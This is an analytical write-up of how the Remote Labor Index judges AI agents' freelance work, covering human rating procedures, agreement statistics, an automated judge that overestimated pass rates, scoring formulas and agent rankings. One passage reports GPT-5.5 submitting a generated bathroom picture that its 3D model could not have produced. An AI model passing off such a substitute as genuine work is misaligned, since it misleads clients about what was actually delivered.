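No computer program can reliably check whether a 3D ring or a web game is good enough, so people judge each agent's work. In 2025 each agent had between two and six successes, so a few mistaken verdicts could have doubled or halved its score.

### One evaluation from start to finish

One client's brief was for a web game called Mega Merge, in which players drop objects into a box and combine matching ones into higher-level items. The game had to have natural falling and bouncing, relaxing background music, touch and mouse controls, and a total size under 5 MB.

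An evaluator opens the project in the viewer, reads the brief and tries the freelancer's version. The evaluator then plays the agent's game and looks for differences that would matter to the client, checking, for example, whether matching objects merge properly and whether the game fits on a phone screen. Any note the researchers have written for the project appears in a pop-up window.

The evaluator then chooses one of three ratings:

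| Rating | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the human reference, or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it | Fail |
| 2 | The agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the human reference, and a reasonable client would accept it | Pass |
| 3 | The same as 2, and the agent's work is better overall than the human reference | Pass |

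The evaluator must also explain the rating in writing, and the researchers later used these explanations to study why agents failed. According to the paper's appendix, some projects had two evaluations instead of three, but this doesn't change the majority verdict, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

Jones reported that the panel had 40 judges. Mazeika and colleagues describe them as a mix of trained workers and subject experts but don't say how many judged work in their own field. All of them first had to study videos and documents about the procedure. The training covered typical faults in AI work, such as unreadable text in pictures, a room that looks different in each file, and using an image generator when the client had asked for vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size.

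### Why the researchers dropped checklists

The researchers first tried a detailed checklist, or rubric, for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet the listed requirements and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

Mega Merge illustrates the difficulty. Anyone can check the file size or whether the score is at the top of the screen. But the client also wanted a "satisfying" sound when an object drops and a "gratifying" one when two objects merge. A dull game with ugly graphics could satisfy almost every item on a checklist. Even if the checklist included both sounds, the evaluator would still have to decide whether they were any good.

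The researchers therefore had evaluators form an overall judgement and defend it, as reviewers of scientific papers and grant applications do. This is also quicker, because evaluators can go straight to whatever looks wrong instead of working through a long list.

By giving up checklists, the study lost a way to credit the parts of a project that an agent did well and to pinpoint where two evaluators disagreed. Checklists also work well when the answers are matters of fact. Brand and Burnham considered a checklist reasonable for APEX-Agents, a test of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law, because each item is a separate fact that a model can check.

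Two later tests at Epoch AI illustrate how much a rubric score can differ from an employer's verdict. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of the organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models scored 65% on the rubric. The following month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models, including newer ones, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Requiring work to meet every item in the rubric would narrow this gap, but work that did so and still looked amateurish would pass.

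Mazeika and colleagues did not publish the results of their checklist trials, so it is unclear how often the two methods led to different verdicts.

### The reasonable client

The researchers told evaluators to think like a reasonable client who had commissioned the project, and to set their own tastes aside. An evaluator who dislikes pastel colours should still pass a pastel logo that suits the brief.

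They also told evaluators to forgive an agent for small faults that the freelancer had made too. If the freelancer's version of Mega Merge had no pause button, for example, and the omission was minor, the agent's version could also leave it out. This rule is fair to the agents, which would otherwise have to follow the brief more strictly than the professional did. But using the freelancer's work as the baseline can also count against an agent, because an unusually good freelancer sets a high standard even if the client would have accepted less.

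Brand and Burnham object that little is known about how the researchers tried to get evaluators to think like paying customers instead of reacting to superficial features. The training described in the paper's appendix partly answers this objection, but the researchers did not test whether it worked, for instance by asking some of the original clients to judge the agents' deliverables.

The original clients might have been stricter or more lenient than the evaluators. A client who ordered a game knows who will play it and what the rest of the website looks like, so they might reject a version that seems fine to a stranger. But clients also care about price, which the rating scale doesn't include. Someone who paid $200 for a logo might have been content with a plainer one for $2. For clients like that, the automation rate understates how much of the agents' work is useful.

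### Knowing which work is the human's

Evaluators know which deliverable came from the freelancer because they use it as the reference. Evaluators who expect AI work to be poor may look harder for faults in it, and their training included a list of faults to look for.

This probably made little difference in 2025, when many deliverables had obvious errors. It matters more as the agents improve and more of the verdicts are close calls. The researchers could measure the effect by hiring a second freelancer for some of the projects and mixing the results in with the agents' work, without telling the evaluators. They would also learn how often a competent professional passes this test.

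### Acceptable, but not as good

The rating scale combines two questions: whether the agent's work is as good as the freelancer's, and whether a client would accept it. A rating of 1 means that a reasonable client would reject the work, and a rating of 2 means that it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's version does. Neither rating would fit an agent's version of the game Mega Merge that runs well and is acceptable to the client but lacks a feature the freelancer included.

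When work is acceptable but worse than the human's, evaluators would choose 2 if they think mainly about the client and 1 if they think mainly about the comparison. A fourth rating for such work would have removed the ambiguity and shown how much of the failed work was usable. Without that information in the published scores, we can't assume that a client would have sent back every project counted as a failure.

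### Twenty minutes per project

The researchers asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on each project. Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average, and a few ran over the limit. Evaluators could stop early, and they had to stop and fail the work as soon as they found a flaw that made it unusable. For example, if Mega Merge wouldn't load, they didn't need to assess its music. Stopping early should rarely change a verdict, but the written explanation may leave out other faults.

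Mazeika and colleagues report that 20 minutes was enough for nearly all projects in preliminary tests, because the agents' errors were often easy to spot. A careful check of a good deliverable would take longer. The apartment redesign, for example, comes with 12 files from the client and requires about 30 from the freelancer. An agent that did everything in the brief would add about 30 more, so an evaluator with 20 minutes would have less than 17 seconds per file. In that time, the evaluator could notice that a bathroom design is missing, but could hardly compare the position of one window across six furniture layouts.

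Evaluators in a hurry are more likely to miss a hidden fault than to see one that isn't there. The time limit therefore probably favours the agents slightly, and more so as their work improves. The researchers expect evaluators to need more time in future.

Judging one agent takes about 137 hours, because each of the 240 projects gets three evaluations of 11.4 minutes each. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that would cost roughly $2,700, nearly five times the $560 or so that an average agent's attempts cost in 2025. Scale AI lists the time and expense of manual judging as a limitation because they make it hard to test new agents often.

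### What 94.4% agreement means

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, and take this as a sign of high reliability. But evaluators will usually agree on any test that nearly everyone fails.

Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of the work without opening a file would agree 95.1% of the time, slightly more often than the trained evaluators did. Out of 1,000 deliverables, they would both fail about 951, disagree on about 49, and both pass fewer than one.

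If each evaluator passes a random share *p* of the work, the chance that they agree is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Chance agreement falls quickly as more work passes:

| Share that each evaluator passes | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|
| 2.5% (Manus, 2025) | 95.1% |
| 8.33% (Opus 4.8, July 2026) | 84.7% |
| 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) | 73.4% |
| 41.3% (Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 51.5% |

An agreement rate of 94.4% would therefore be strong evidence of reliability if it came from judging Fable 5's work. The Center for AI Safety did not report an agreement rate when it announced the July 2026 scores. Brand and Burnham noted in February 2026 that the number of judges in the later rounds was also unknown.

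The researchers' target for evaluator agreement during training was easy to meet for the same reason. They revised the instructions and checked the evaluators' work until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of projects. Two people who each passed 8% of the projects at random would have met that target.

The number of passes is better evidence that the evaluators shared a standard. A deliverable passes only if at least two of three evaluators accept it, and evaluators guessing at random would seldom accept the same one. If each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables, an agent would pass on fewer than one project in 240, on average. Manus passed on six, and the seven runs in the study (six agents, with GPT-5 in two scaffolds) averaged about four each, with 27 passes in 1,680 attempts.

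A good deal of the work was also borderline. If 94.4% is the average agreement between pairs of evaluators, then pairs disagreed 5.6% of the time. When three people split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the vote would have been split on about 8.4% of the deliverables. Only 1.6% passed, so in most of the split votes one evaluator must have wanted to pass the work and been outvoted. That would have happened roughly four times for each success. The estimate is rough because the paper doesn't define its agreement measure or publish the votes, and an audit that overturned many passes would change the ratio. Still, it suggests the scores would have been considerably higher if one evaluator's approval had been enough.

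Evaluators agreed less often when they made closer judgments in a separate exercise. They compared two agents' deliverables and chose one or called it a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, but picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time. The researchers expect agreement on whether work passes to fall too as the agents' work improves, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

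### Rechecking the passes and the failures

A small rate of mistaken passes would badly distort a score this low. Each agent failed well over 200 projects, so if evaluators mistakenly passed one failure in a hundred, an agent would gain two or three successes, about the difference between Manus and GPT-5. The researchers therefore rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had rated at least as good as the human's. This was sensible and took little work, because there were so few. They did not report how many verdicts they changed.

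The researchers checked the failures much less thoroughly. Two of the paper's authors themselves judged one agent's deliverable from each of 50 randomly chosen projects. They found no case in which the evaluators had wrongly preferred the human's work, and concluded with 95% confidence that the error rate was at most 5.8%.

The 5.8% is an upper limit on how common such mistakes are likely to be, given that the sample contained none. If a share *e* of the verdicts were wrong in this way, the chance of finding none in 50 would be (1 − *e*)^50, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 5.8%.

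This limit is more than twice the headline score of 2.5%. Manus failed 234 projects, and 5.8% of those is about 14. If evaluators had wrongly failed that many, Manus would have completed about 20 projects instead of six, and its automation rate would be roughly 8%. There is no sign that this happened, since the recheck found no errors and much of the failed work was plainly bad. But a sample of 50 is too small to rule it out. The limit also applies to the agents as a group, so the error rate for Manus alone could be different.

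Mazeika and colleagues call this error the false negative rate. That term normally means the share of good work that evaluators fail, a different quantity that the recheck could hardly measure. If 2.5% of deliverables were acceptable, a random sample of 50 would contain only one or two of them on average, and would have a 28% chance of containing none. Even if evaluators had wrongly failed as many deliverables as they passed, and so missed half of the acceptable work, the recheck would still have had about a 45% chance of finding no wrongly failed work.

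A larger sample would have removed much of this uncertainty. If 300 rechecks had found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would have been 1%. At the evaluators' average speed, 300 rechecks would take about 57 hours, less than half the time needed to judge a single agent with three evaluators per project.

The researchers rechecked all of the passes but only about 3% of the failures, so they were more likely to catch work wrongly passed than work wrongly failed. Any mistakes that remain in the 2025 verdicts are therefore more likely to have made the scores too low than too high. Majority voting removes most random errors, but it can't correct a mistake that all three evaluators make, such as judging a file to be broken because the viewer displays it badly.

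### The automated judge

An AI model that could judge the work would remove most of the cost. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to test this for the July 2026 evaluations. The judge was an agent that opened both deliverables in real programs, inspected them as a client might, and decided whether the AI's work was acceptable.

The researchers first calibrated the judge on four older models: Manus 1.6 Max, GPT-5.2 and versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Opus. Human evaluators had passed 3.3% of those models' work overall. The researchers adjusted a single threshold, which determined how good work had to be to pass, until the judge's overall rate was about the same. They then used the judge on two newer models:

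| Model | Pass rate from people | Pass rate from the automated judge | Judge's rate divided by people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | About 3% | About 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 |

In whole projects, the judge passed 43 of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people passed 15. Even if the 43 included all 15, the other 28 were ones that people had rejected. For Opus 4.8, people had rejected at least 25 of the 45 deliverables that the judge passed. Other reasonable thresholds led to similar overestimates.

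The close match on the earlier models is weak evidence that the judge ever worked well, because the researchers had set the threshold to produce that total. A judge can pass the right number of projects while choosing the wrong ones, and the Center for AI Safety has not published a project-by-project comparison.

Here too, the problem would not have been visible from the raw agreement rate. If the judge had wrongly passed 28 projects and made no other mistakes, it would have agreed with people on 88% of GPT-5.5's projects while almost tripling the model's score. A judge that automatically failed every project would have agreed with people on 94%.

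The judge was much better at ranking the models. The Spearman correlation between its ranking and the human one was 0.90, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. It placed both newer models well above the others. However, the experiment included only six models, and the easiest part of ranking them was separating the two new ones from the four old ones. The judge was less accurate about the size of the gaps between models. People passed five more projects for Opus 4.8 than for GPT-5.5, while the judge passed only two more.

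### Why the judge passed bad work

The Center for AI Safety attributes the overestimates to the judge's poor computer skills. Like the critic in the worker-critic loop, the judge has to operate professional programs, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the agents whose work it assesses.

Such a judge can miss a mismatch between a picture and the 3D model it is supposed to show. For the apartment redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive bathroom picture made with an image generator. A render is normally calculated from the 3D model, so the two should show the same room, but GPT-5.5's misshapen model could not have produced that picture. The client would have found out when they tried to move a fitting or look at the room from another angle.

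A judge that looks only at the picture will see a good bathroom. It has to open the 3D file, turn the model around and compare it with the picture to catch the substitution. The Center for AI Safety uses the case to illustrate the weakness and doesn't say how its automated judge rated this deliverable. A human evaluator short of time could make the same mistake, although the training warned about inconsistencies between files.

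The worker-critic loop may have made the judge's task harder. Because an AI critic had already reviewed the work, the faults left in the finished deliverables were more likely to be ones that an AI reviewer overlooks. An automated judge that overlooks similar faults would then accept too many deliverables. The Center for AI Safety has not tested this explanation, but it would fit with the judge doing worse on the newer models.

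OpenAI found a smaller problem with the automated grader for GDPval, its test of tasks from 44 occupations. According to the Center for AI Safety, the grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. OpenAI concluded that the grader could not fully replace the experts. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing and typically produce text or office documents, which a model can read more easily than it can inspect a 3D scene.

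An automated judge could still save human evaluators some work by discarding the obvious failures. For GPT-5.5, people would have reviewed 43 deliverables instead of 240. This would be safe only if the judge almost never rejects work that people would pass, and the published totals don't show whether that is true.

For now, scores from people and from an automated judge are not comparable, so readers of a new result need to know which kind it is. Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 on its product page but doesn't say there who judged the work, and refers readers to a separate technical document for the method.

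## Calculating the scores

The researchers use the evaluators' verdicts to calculate four measures. The automation rate is the percentage of projects an agent completed successfully, and the Elo score compares agents with one another. Dollars earned is the total that humans charged for the projects the agent completed, and autoflation estimates how much cheaper it has become to complete the whole set of projects. These measures can differ widely. An agent that completed only the most expensive project would have an automation rate of 0.4% but would have earned almost 16% of the total price of all the projects.

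### Automation rate

The automation rate is the number of projects an agent completes successfully divided by the total number of projects. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, succeeded on 2 of the 240 projects, a rate of 0.83%. Each project is worth 0.42 percentage points, so no score can change by less than that.

The 2025 rates confirm that the scores cover all 240 projects, not only the 230 private ones. The table compares the rates on Scale AI's leaderboard with the percentages that each possible count would produce:

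| Projects completed | As a share of 240 | As a share of 230 | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83% | 0.87% | 0.83% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 1.30% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.67% |
| 5 | 2.08% | 2.17% | 2.08% |
| 6 | 2.50% | 2.61% | 2.50% |

Later scores also fit a total of 240 projects, with 2.92%, 3.75% and 4.17% corresponding to seven, nine and ten projects. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) lists three scores that Anthropic published in November 2026: 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The first two fit either 240 or 230, since 99 of 240 and 95 of 230 both round to 41.3%. The third fits only 240, as 50 projects. These counts are calculated from rounded percentages, but the match is too regular to be an accident. The choice of total makes little difference to the scores, at most 0.1 points for the 2025 agents.

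Leaving projects unjudged can affect a score considerably. Fable 5 first scored 16.1%, when evaluators had not yet judged 22 of its projects. The Decoder pointed out that the score would have been 14.6% if the model had failed all 22 and 23.8% if it had passed them all.

Scale AI gives no confidence interval for the automation rate. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, six successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 5%.

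The rate is easy to understand and doesn't depend on which other agents are in the test. But it gives no credit for near misses and no extra credit for work that is better than the professional's.

### Elo score

When nearly every project is a failure, the automation rate ignores most of what evaluators can observe. Manus and Gemini 2.5 Pro had eight successes between them, so there were at least 232 projects that both failed. On such a project, one agent might deliver eight seconds of an eight-minute video, and another might deliver all eight minutes with a robotic voice-over. Both get zero, although the second is much closer to what the client wanted.

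The Elo score, named after a rating system for chess players, also uses these failures. An evaluator sees two agents' deliverables for the same project, with the freelancer's version as a reference, and judges which is closer to satisfying the brief and which is of higher overall quality. For each judgment, the evaluator can choose either agent or call them equal.

If at least one agent failed the project, only the answer about the brief counts. If both succeeded, the answer about quality counts instead. This order makes sense because a client has no use for a beautiful animation of the wrong product, but can reasonably choose between two acceptable versions by quality. The answer about the brief must have decided almost every comparison in 2025, since so few projects had even one success.

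Mazeika and colleagues compared each pair of agents on a random sample of projects, with at least ten projects per pair and a median of 25, because judging all 21 pairs from the study's seven runs on all 240 projects would have required 5,040 comparisons. They randomised the order in which the two agents appeared. Two evaluators judged each comparison, with a third if the first two disagreed. An evaluation took 17.4 minutes on average, one and a half times as long as a pass-or-fail judgement.

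The researchers then calculated how often evaluators preferred each agent in a pair, counting a tie as half a win for each. If evaluators preferred agent A on 12 of 25 projects, preferred agent B on five, and rated the other eight equal, A's share of wins would be (12 + 4) ÷ 25, or 64%.

### From comparisons to a single scale

The shares for different pairs are rarely fully consistent with each other. For example, evaluators might compare each pair of three agents, A, B and C, the same number of times, and prefer A to B 70% of the time (odds of 2.33 to 1) and B to C 60% of the time (1.5 to 1). If each agent had one fixed strength, the odds for A against C would be the product, 3.5 to 1, and evaluators would prefer A 78% of the time. But when they compare A and C directly, they might prefer A only 70% of the time.

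The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons, finds the set of strengths that best fits all the results together. For these invented figures, it would give A a 67% chance of beating B, B a 57% chance of beating C, and A a 73% chance of beating C. None of these matches the observed share exactly, because one set of strengths has to fit all three pairs. Every comparison therefore affects the estimated strength of every agent. This is useful when some pairs have only ten projects in common, because changing one win to a loss would then move the pair's observed share by ten percentage points.

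The last step is to put the strengths on a familiar scale. The researchers set the human reference at 1,000 and stretch the scale so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If one agent scores *d* points more than another, its expected share is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Manus scored about 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 411, a gap of 98 points. That gives odds of 1.76 to 1, so evaluators would prefer Manus about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The invented pair with 12 wins, five losses and eight ties would have the same gap. Manus's automation rate was three times that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

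Only the differences between scores are meaningful, because adding 1,000 to every score would leave all the odds unchanged. Manus's score of 509 therefore doesn't mean that it was half as good as a professional.

The gap between the agents and the human reference needs particular caution. Manus's score of 509 is 491 points below the human reference, which would give it an expected share of about 5.6% against the freelancers, but its automation rate was 2.5%. Counting ties as half a win makes the mismatch larger, because a rating of 2 is a tie. Manus's six successes would then equal three to six wins in 240, which corresponds to an Elo score between 241 and 364.

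The other runs have the same problem. On average, the seven Elo scores imply a share of 4.1% against the freelancers, while only 1.6% of the deliverables passed. Mazeika and colleagues describe the two measures as fully compatible and don't discuss this difference. It may come from the fitting procedure, since some versions are designed to pull extreme scores towards the middle. The published Elo scores make the agents look closer to the professionals than the direct verdicts do. The scores are more useful for comparing agents with one another.

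A higher Elo score does not guarantee more usable work. ChatGPT agent scored 454 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 441, but Sonnet 4.5 completed five projects and ChatGPT agent completed three. An agent can raise its Elo score by producing better work that is still unacceptable, which is a sign of progress for researchers but of little use to a client.

### How reliable the comparisons are

The 56.9% agreement on the Elo comparisons, though much lower, is better evidence of a shared standard than the 94.4% agreement on whether work passed, because it is far above the 33% expected by chance.

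Two evaluators chose opposite winners in 5.9% of cases. In another 37.2%, one preferred an agent and the other called the two agents equal. If evaluators picked among the three answers at random with equal probability, they would choose opposite winners 22% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evaluators nearly always agree about which agent is ahead.

That conclusion depends on how often evaluators called the work equal, which the paper does not report. If they did so a third of the time, the published percentages would mean that two evaluators chose the same winner about seven times as often as opposite winners. If they did so two thirds of the time, the ratio would be only about 1.5 to one, and opposite choices would be rare mainly because evaluators seldom chose a winner.

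The agreement rate is high enough to support conclusions about large differences across many projects, but a single comparison is weak evidence. If the three evaluators give three different answers, the researchers record a tie. Ties and random mistakes both move an agent's share towards 50%, so on average the published gaps between agents are probably smaller than the real ones.

To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers drew 100 new sets of projects at random from the ones they had compared, allowing repeats, and recalculated the scores for each set. They took a 95% confidence interval from the spread of the results. One hundred redraws is rather few, because only two or three results lie beyond each end of the interval.

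### Dollars earned

Dollars earned is the total that human freelancers charged for the projects an agent completed. Manus earned $1,720, or 1.2% of the possible total, which is less than half its automation rate.

This is because prices were spread unevenly. If all six of Manus's projects had a recorded price, their average was about $287, which is more than the median of $200 but less than half the mean of $632.60. Six projects chosen at random would also usually bring in less than 2.5% of the money, because they would usually miss the most expensive ones. Manus's low earnings are therefore not good evidence that it could do only unusually cheap work.

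Because the agents had so few successes, their total earnings also depend heavily on which projects they happened to complete. Grok 4 earned $858 from five projects, and GPT-5 in the computer-use scaffold earned the same amount from two. The identical totals may be a coincidence or a mistake in the paper's table. An agent that completed the single $22,500 project would have earned 13 times as much as Manus did from its six successes.

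An agent that completed one of the few projects without a recorded price would gain in automation rate but earn nothing.

The name of the measure is slightly misleading because no client paid the agents. The measure values an agent's work at the freelancer's price, although a client who knew it had cost only a few dollars to produce might expect a discount. Mazeika and colleagues also call the $143,991 the "profit" from completing every project, but it is revenue, because they subtract no costs.

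Costs would take up most of Manus's $1,720. Attempting all 240 projects would cost about $560, leaving $1,160. Someone would then have to find the six good deliverables among the 240. At the evaluators' average speed, this would take one person about 46 hours, or roughly $900 at $20 an hour. That would leave about $250, before the cost of dealing with clients.

### Autoflation

Autoflation, a blend of "automation" and "deflation", does include what the AI costs. It treats the projects as a fixed basket of goods, much as a consumer price index does, and measures how far the price of the basket falls when the buyer chooses the cheapest successful method for each project:

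autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs ÷ sum of the human costs)

The lowest cost for a project is either the freelancer's price or the cost of running an agent that completed it. The formula treats an agent's cost as infinite if it fails. When an agent fails or costs more than the freelancer, the buyer uses the freelancer and the project contributes no saving.

In a hypothetical set of three projects, the human prices are $200, $600 and $2,000, a total of $2,800. An agent completes the first project for $5 and fails the other two, which still cost their human prices. The set now costs $5 + $600 + $2,000 = $2,605, a saving of $195, so autoflation is 195 ÷ 2,800, or about 7%.

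Scale AI's leaderboard page instead lists "Cost Savings", the percentage saved on each project, averaged over all projects. In the example, the buyer saves 97.5% on the first project and nothing on the other two, so the average is 32.5%. A percentage saved on a $200 project counts as much as the same percentage saved on a $2,000 one. When agents are cheap to run, this measure is almost the same as the automation rate.

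The table shows how each measure would change if the agent completed the $2,000 project instead, or if it needed $150 to complete the $200 one:

| Measure | $200 project for $5 | $2,000 project for $5 | $200 project for $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Dollars earned | $200 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Autoflation | 7.0% | 71.3% | 1.8% |
| Cost Savings | 32.5% | 33.3% | 8.3% |

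Autoflation also describes the agents as a group. If a second agent completed the $600 project for $20, the basket would cost $2,025 and autoflation would rise to almost 28%, although each agent had completed only one project. Adding an agent can never lower the figure, however bad the agent is. Mistaken passes therefore accumulate, because wrongly passing any one agent's work is enough to make a project look cheap. Mazeika and colleagues cite this sensitivity as a reason for rechecking every pass.

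The Remote Labor Index paper plots autoflation over time and describes it as close to its lowest possible value. The paper's other figures allow a rough check. The seven runs earned $6,626 between them. Autoflation would have been at most 4.6% if no two runs had completed the same project, and a little over 1% if Manus's six successes had included everything the other runs completed.

The main weakness of the formula is that it leaves out the cost of failed attempts. This hardly mattered at the 2025 average of $2.34 per attempt. But suppose the agent in the example cost $150 for each of the three projects and still completed only the first. The buyer would pay $450 for the agent and $2,600 for freelancers. The total of $3,050 is 9% more than hiring freelancers from the start, yet the formula gives a saving of 1.8%. The buyer would get that saving only by knowing in advance which projects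 the agent could do.

Attempts have since become much more expensive. At Fable 5's limit of $150 per project, 240 attempts would cost $36,000, a quarter of what the freelancers charged for the whole set. The actual cost was presumably lower.

The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 announcement gives only automation rates for the new models, with no Elo scores, dollars earned or autoflation. Elo scores are less necessary now that the leading agents complete dozens of projects, but the money figures would still be useful. Fable 5's roughly 38 successes could be worth a few thousand dollars or several tens of thousands, depending on whether they include the most expensive projects.

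## Reading the ranking of agents, from Manus to Fable 5

Manus ranked first in October 2025, but its lead over the other five agents could easily be due to chance. The differences were clearer in July 2026, when Opus 4.8 completed 20 projects and Fable 5 completed 38. Those newer models also worked in a better setup, which may explain part of the rise in scores.

### The October 2025 results

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Elo score | Dollars earned |
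|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 509 | $1,720 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | 468 | $858 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | 441 | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 (in OpenHands) | 4 | 1.7% | 436 | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | 454 | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | 411 | $210 |

WIRED magazine reported that the top agent earned $1,810, which is $90 more than Mazeika and colleagues give. The higher figure may come from an earlier draft of the paper, and it doesn't change the ranking.

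Manus is first and Gemini 2.5 Pro last on all three measures. The order of the four agents between them depends on the measure. ChatGPT agent is third by Elo score and fifth by the other two, while Grok 4 is second by Elo score and fourth by earnings. Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 completed five projects each, but Sonnet 4.5's were worth $422 more in total, a difference that one moderately expensive project could explain.

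### Six successes against two

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The range is roughly 1.2% to 5.3% for Manus's six successes and 0.2% to 3.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's two. (These figures use Wilson's method, which works well for rates near zero.) A true rate of 2% would fit both results.

The intervals are calculated as if the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, which they are not. Even the results on these 240 projects alone could partly reflect luck, because each agent attempted each project only once and a second attempt might have gone differently.

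Comparing two intervals is also a crude way to compare two agents that attempted the same projects. Both agents will probably fail a very hard project, and that doesn't show which is better. The proper method is McNemar's test, which uses only the projects that one agent completed and the other failed. If the agents are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that succeeded on any of those projects.

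Mazeika and colleagues did not publish results for each project, so outsiders can't run this test exactly, but they can work out the limits from the totals. In the case most favourable to Manus, it completed both of Gemini 2.5 Pro's projects and four others. Two equally good agents would split those four projects four to zero 12.5% of the time. If the two agents had no successes in common, the split would be six to two, and equally good agents would produce a gap at least that large 29% of the time. Statisticians usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference real. The gap between first and last place therefore fails the test however the successes overlapped, and so do the smaller gaps in the table.

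Together, the six agents succeeded in 25 of 1,440 attempts, or 1.7%. If they were equally good, and each had a 1.7% chance on every project, the best of the six would complete about seven projects on average. Manus completed six. The six scores are slightly closer together than this model predicts, perhaps because a few projects were easy for several agents and most were too hard for all of them.

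The Elo scores draw on far more information, but they are also uncertain. With 25 projects compared for a typical pair of agents, the standard error is around 40 to 60 Elo points, depending on how often evaluators called a tie. Pooling the results for all the pairs reduces the error, but probably not enough to rank the four middle agents, whose scores are within 32 points of one another. Manus's 41-point lead over Grok 4 is better evidence than its lead of one project, though still modest. It means evaluators would prefer Manus's work about 56% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

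The October 2025 results therefore show that all six agents failed almost every project, but they don't establish that Manus was the best.

### Did newer models do better?

Mazeika and colleagues write that the Elo rankings "generally reflect" better performance by newer models, which they take as a sign that the index can detect progress. Scale AI makes the stronger claim that newer models "consistently rank higher" than older ones.

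Newer agents don't consistently rank higher in the table. Manus produced most of its work in June 2025 and came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last, and the version on Scale AI's leaderboard is labelled 5 June, so it is about as old as Manus's work. Grok 4 and ChatGPT agent came out in July, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Sonnet 4.5, the newest, is fourth of six by Elo score.

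The newer agent has the higher Elo score in at most six of the 15 possible pairs of the six agents, fewer than the seven or eight expected from a random order. Without Manus, whose scaffold may have mattered more than the age of its model, the newer agent is ahead in five of the remaining ten pairs.

The automation rates fit the claim somewhat better. With Manus again excluded, the newer agent completed more projects in seven of the ten pairs, fewer in two, and the same number in one. But four of those seven pairs involve Gemini 2.5 Pro, and most of the others differ by one or two projects. All six agents also came out within about four months of one another, which is a short period for judging a trend.

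Later results provide a better test because they include several versions from the same company, and no company's score fell from one version to the next. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed four projects, GPT-5.2 completed five or six depending on the run, and GPT-5.5 completed 15. Anthropic's successive Opus models completed nine, ten and 20. The first two versions of Manus completed six each and the third completed seven, while Google's Gemini went from two to three.

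A newer model doesn't always rank above an older one from another company. The Decoder pointed out that Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, was near the bottom of the leaderboard, behind much older systems. It completed 1.25% of the projects, half as many as Manus had in June. A poor setup may have contributed to the low score, but Scale AI doesn't name the scaffold it used.

### From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5

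The scores rose slowly at first. The table lists the runs published after the original study and up to July 2026, with the number of projects worked out from the percentages:

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 1.25% | 0.4–3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 (default) | 5 | 2.08% | 0.9–4.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 6 | 2.50% | 1.2–5.3% |
| Manus 1.5 | 6 | 2.50% | 1.2–5.3% |
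| Manus 1.6 Max | 7 | 2.92% | 1.4–5.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3.75% | 2.0–7.0% |
| Opus 4.6 (in Claude Cowork) | 10 | 4.17% | 2.3–7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.25% | 3.8–10.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.33% | 5.5–12.5% |
| Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8–21.0% |

Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's office-work agent Claude Cowork, held the record on the Remote Labor Index until the Center for AI Safety announced the results for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

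The same paired test shows which of these steps are larger than luck would explain. The last two columns give the chance that two equally good agents would score at least this far apart. One column assumes that the higher-scoring agent also completed everything the lower-scoring one did, and the other assumes that they had no successes in common, so the true chance must lie between the two values.

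| Comparison | Successes | Chance if all of the lower agent's successes are shared | Chance if none are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and the original Manus | 10 and 6 | 12.5% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 | 15 and 10 | 6% | 42% |
| Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 20 and 15 | 6% | 50% |
| Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 | 20 and 10 | 0.2% | 10% |
| Opus 4.8 and the original Manus | 20 and 6 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 | 38 and 20 | Below 0.01% | 2.5% |

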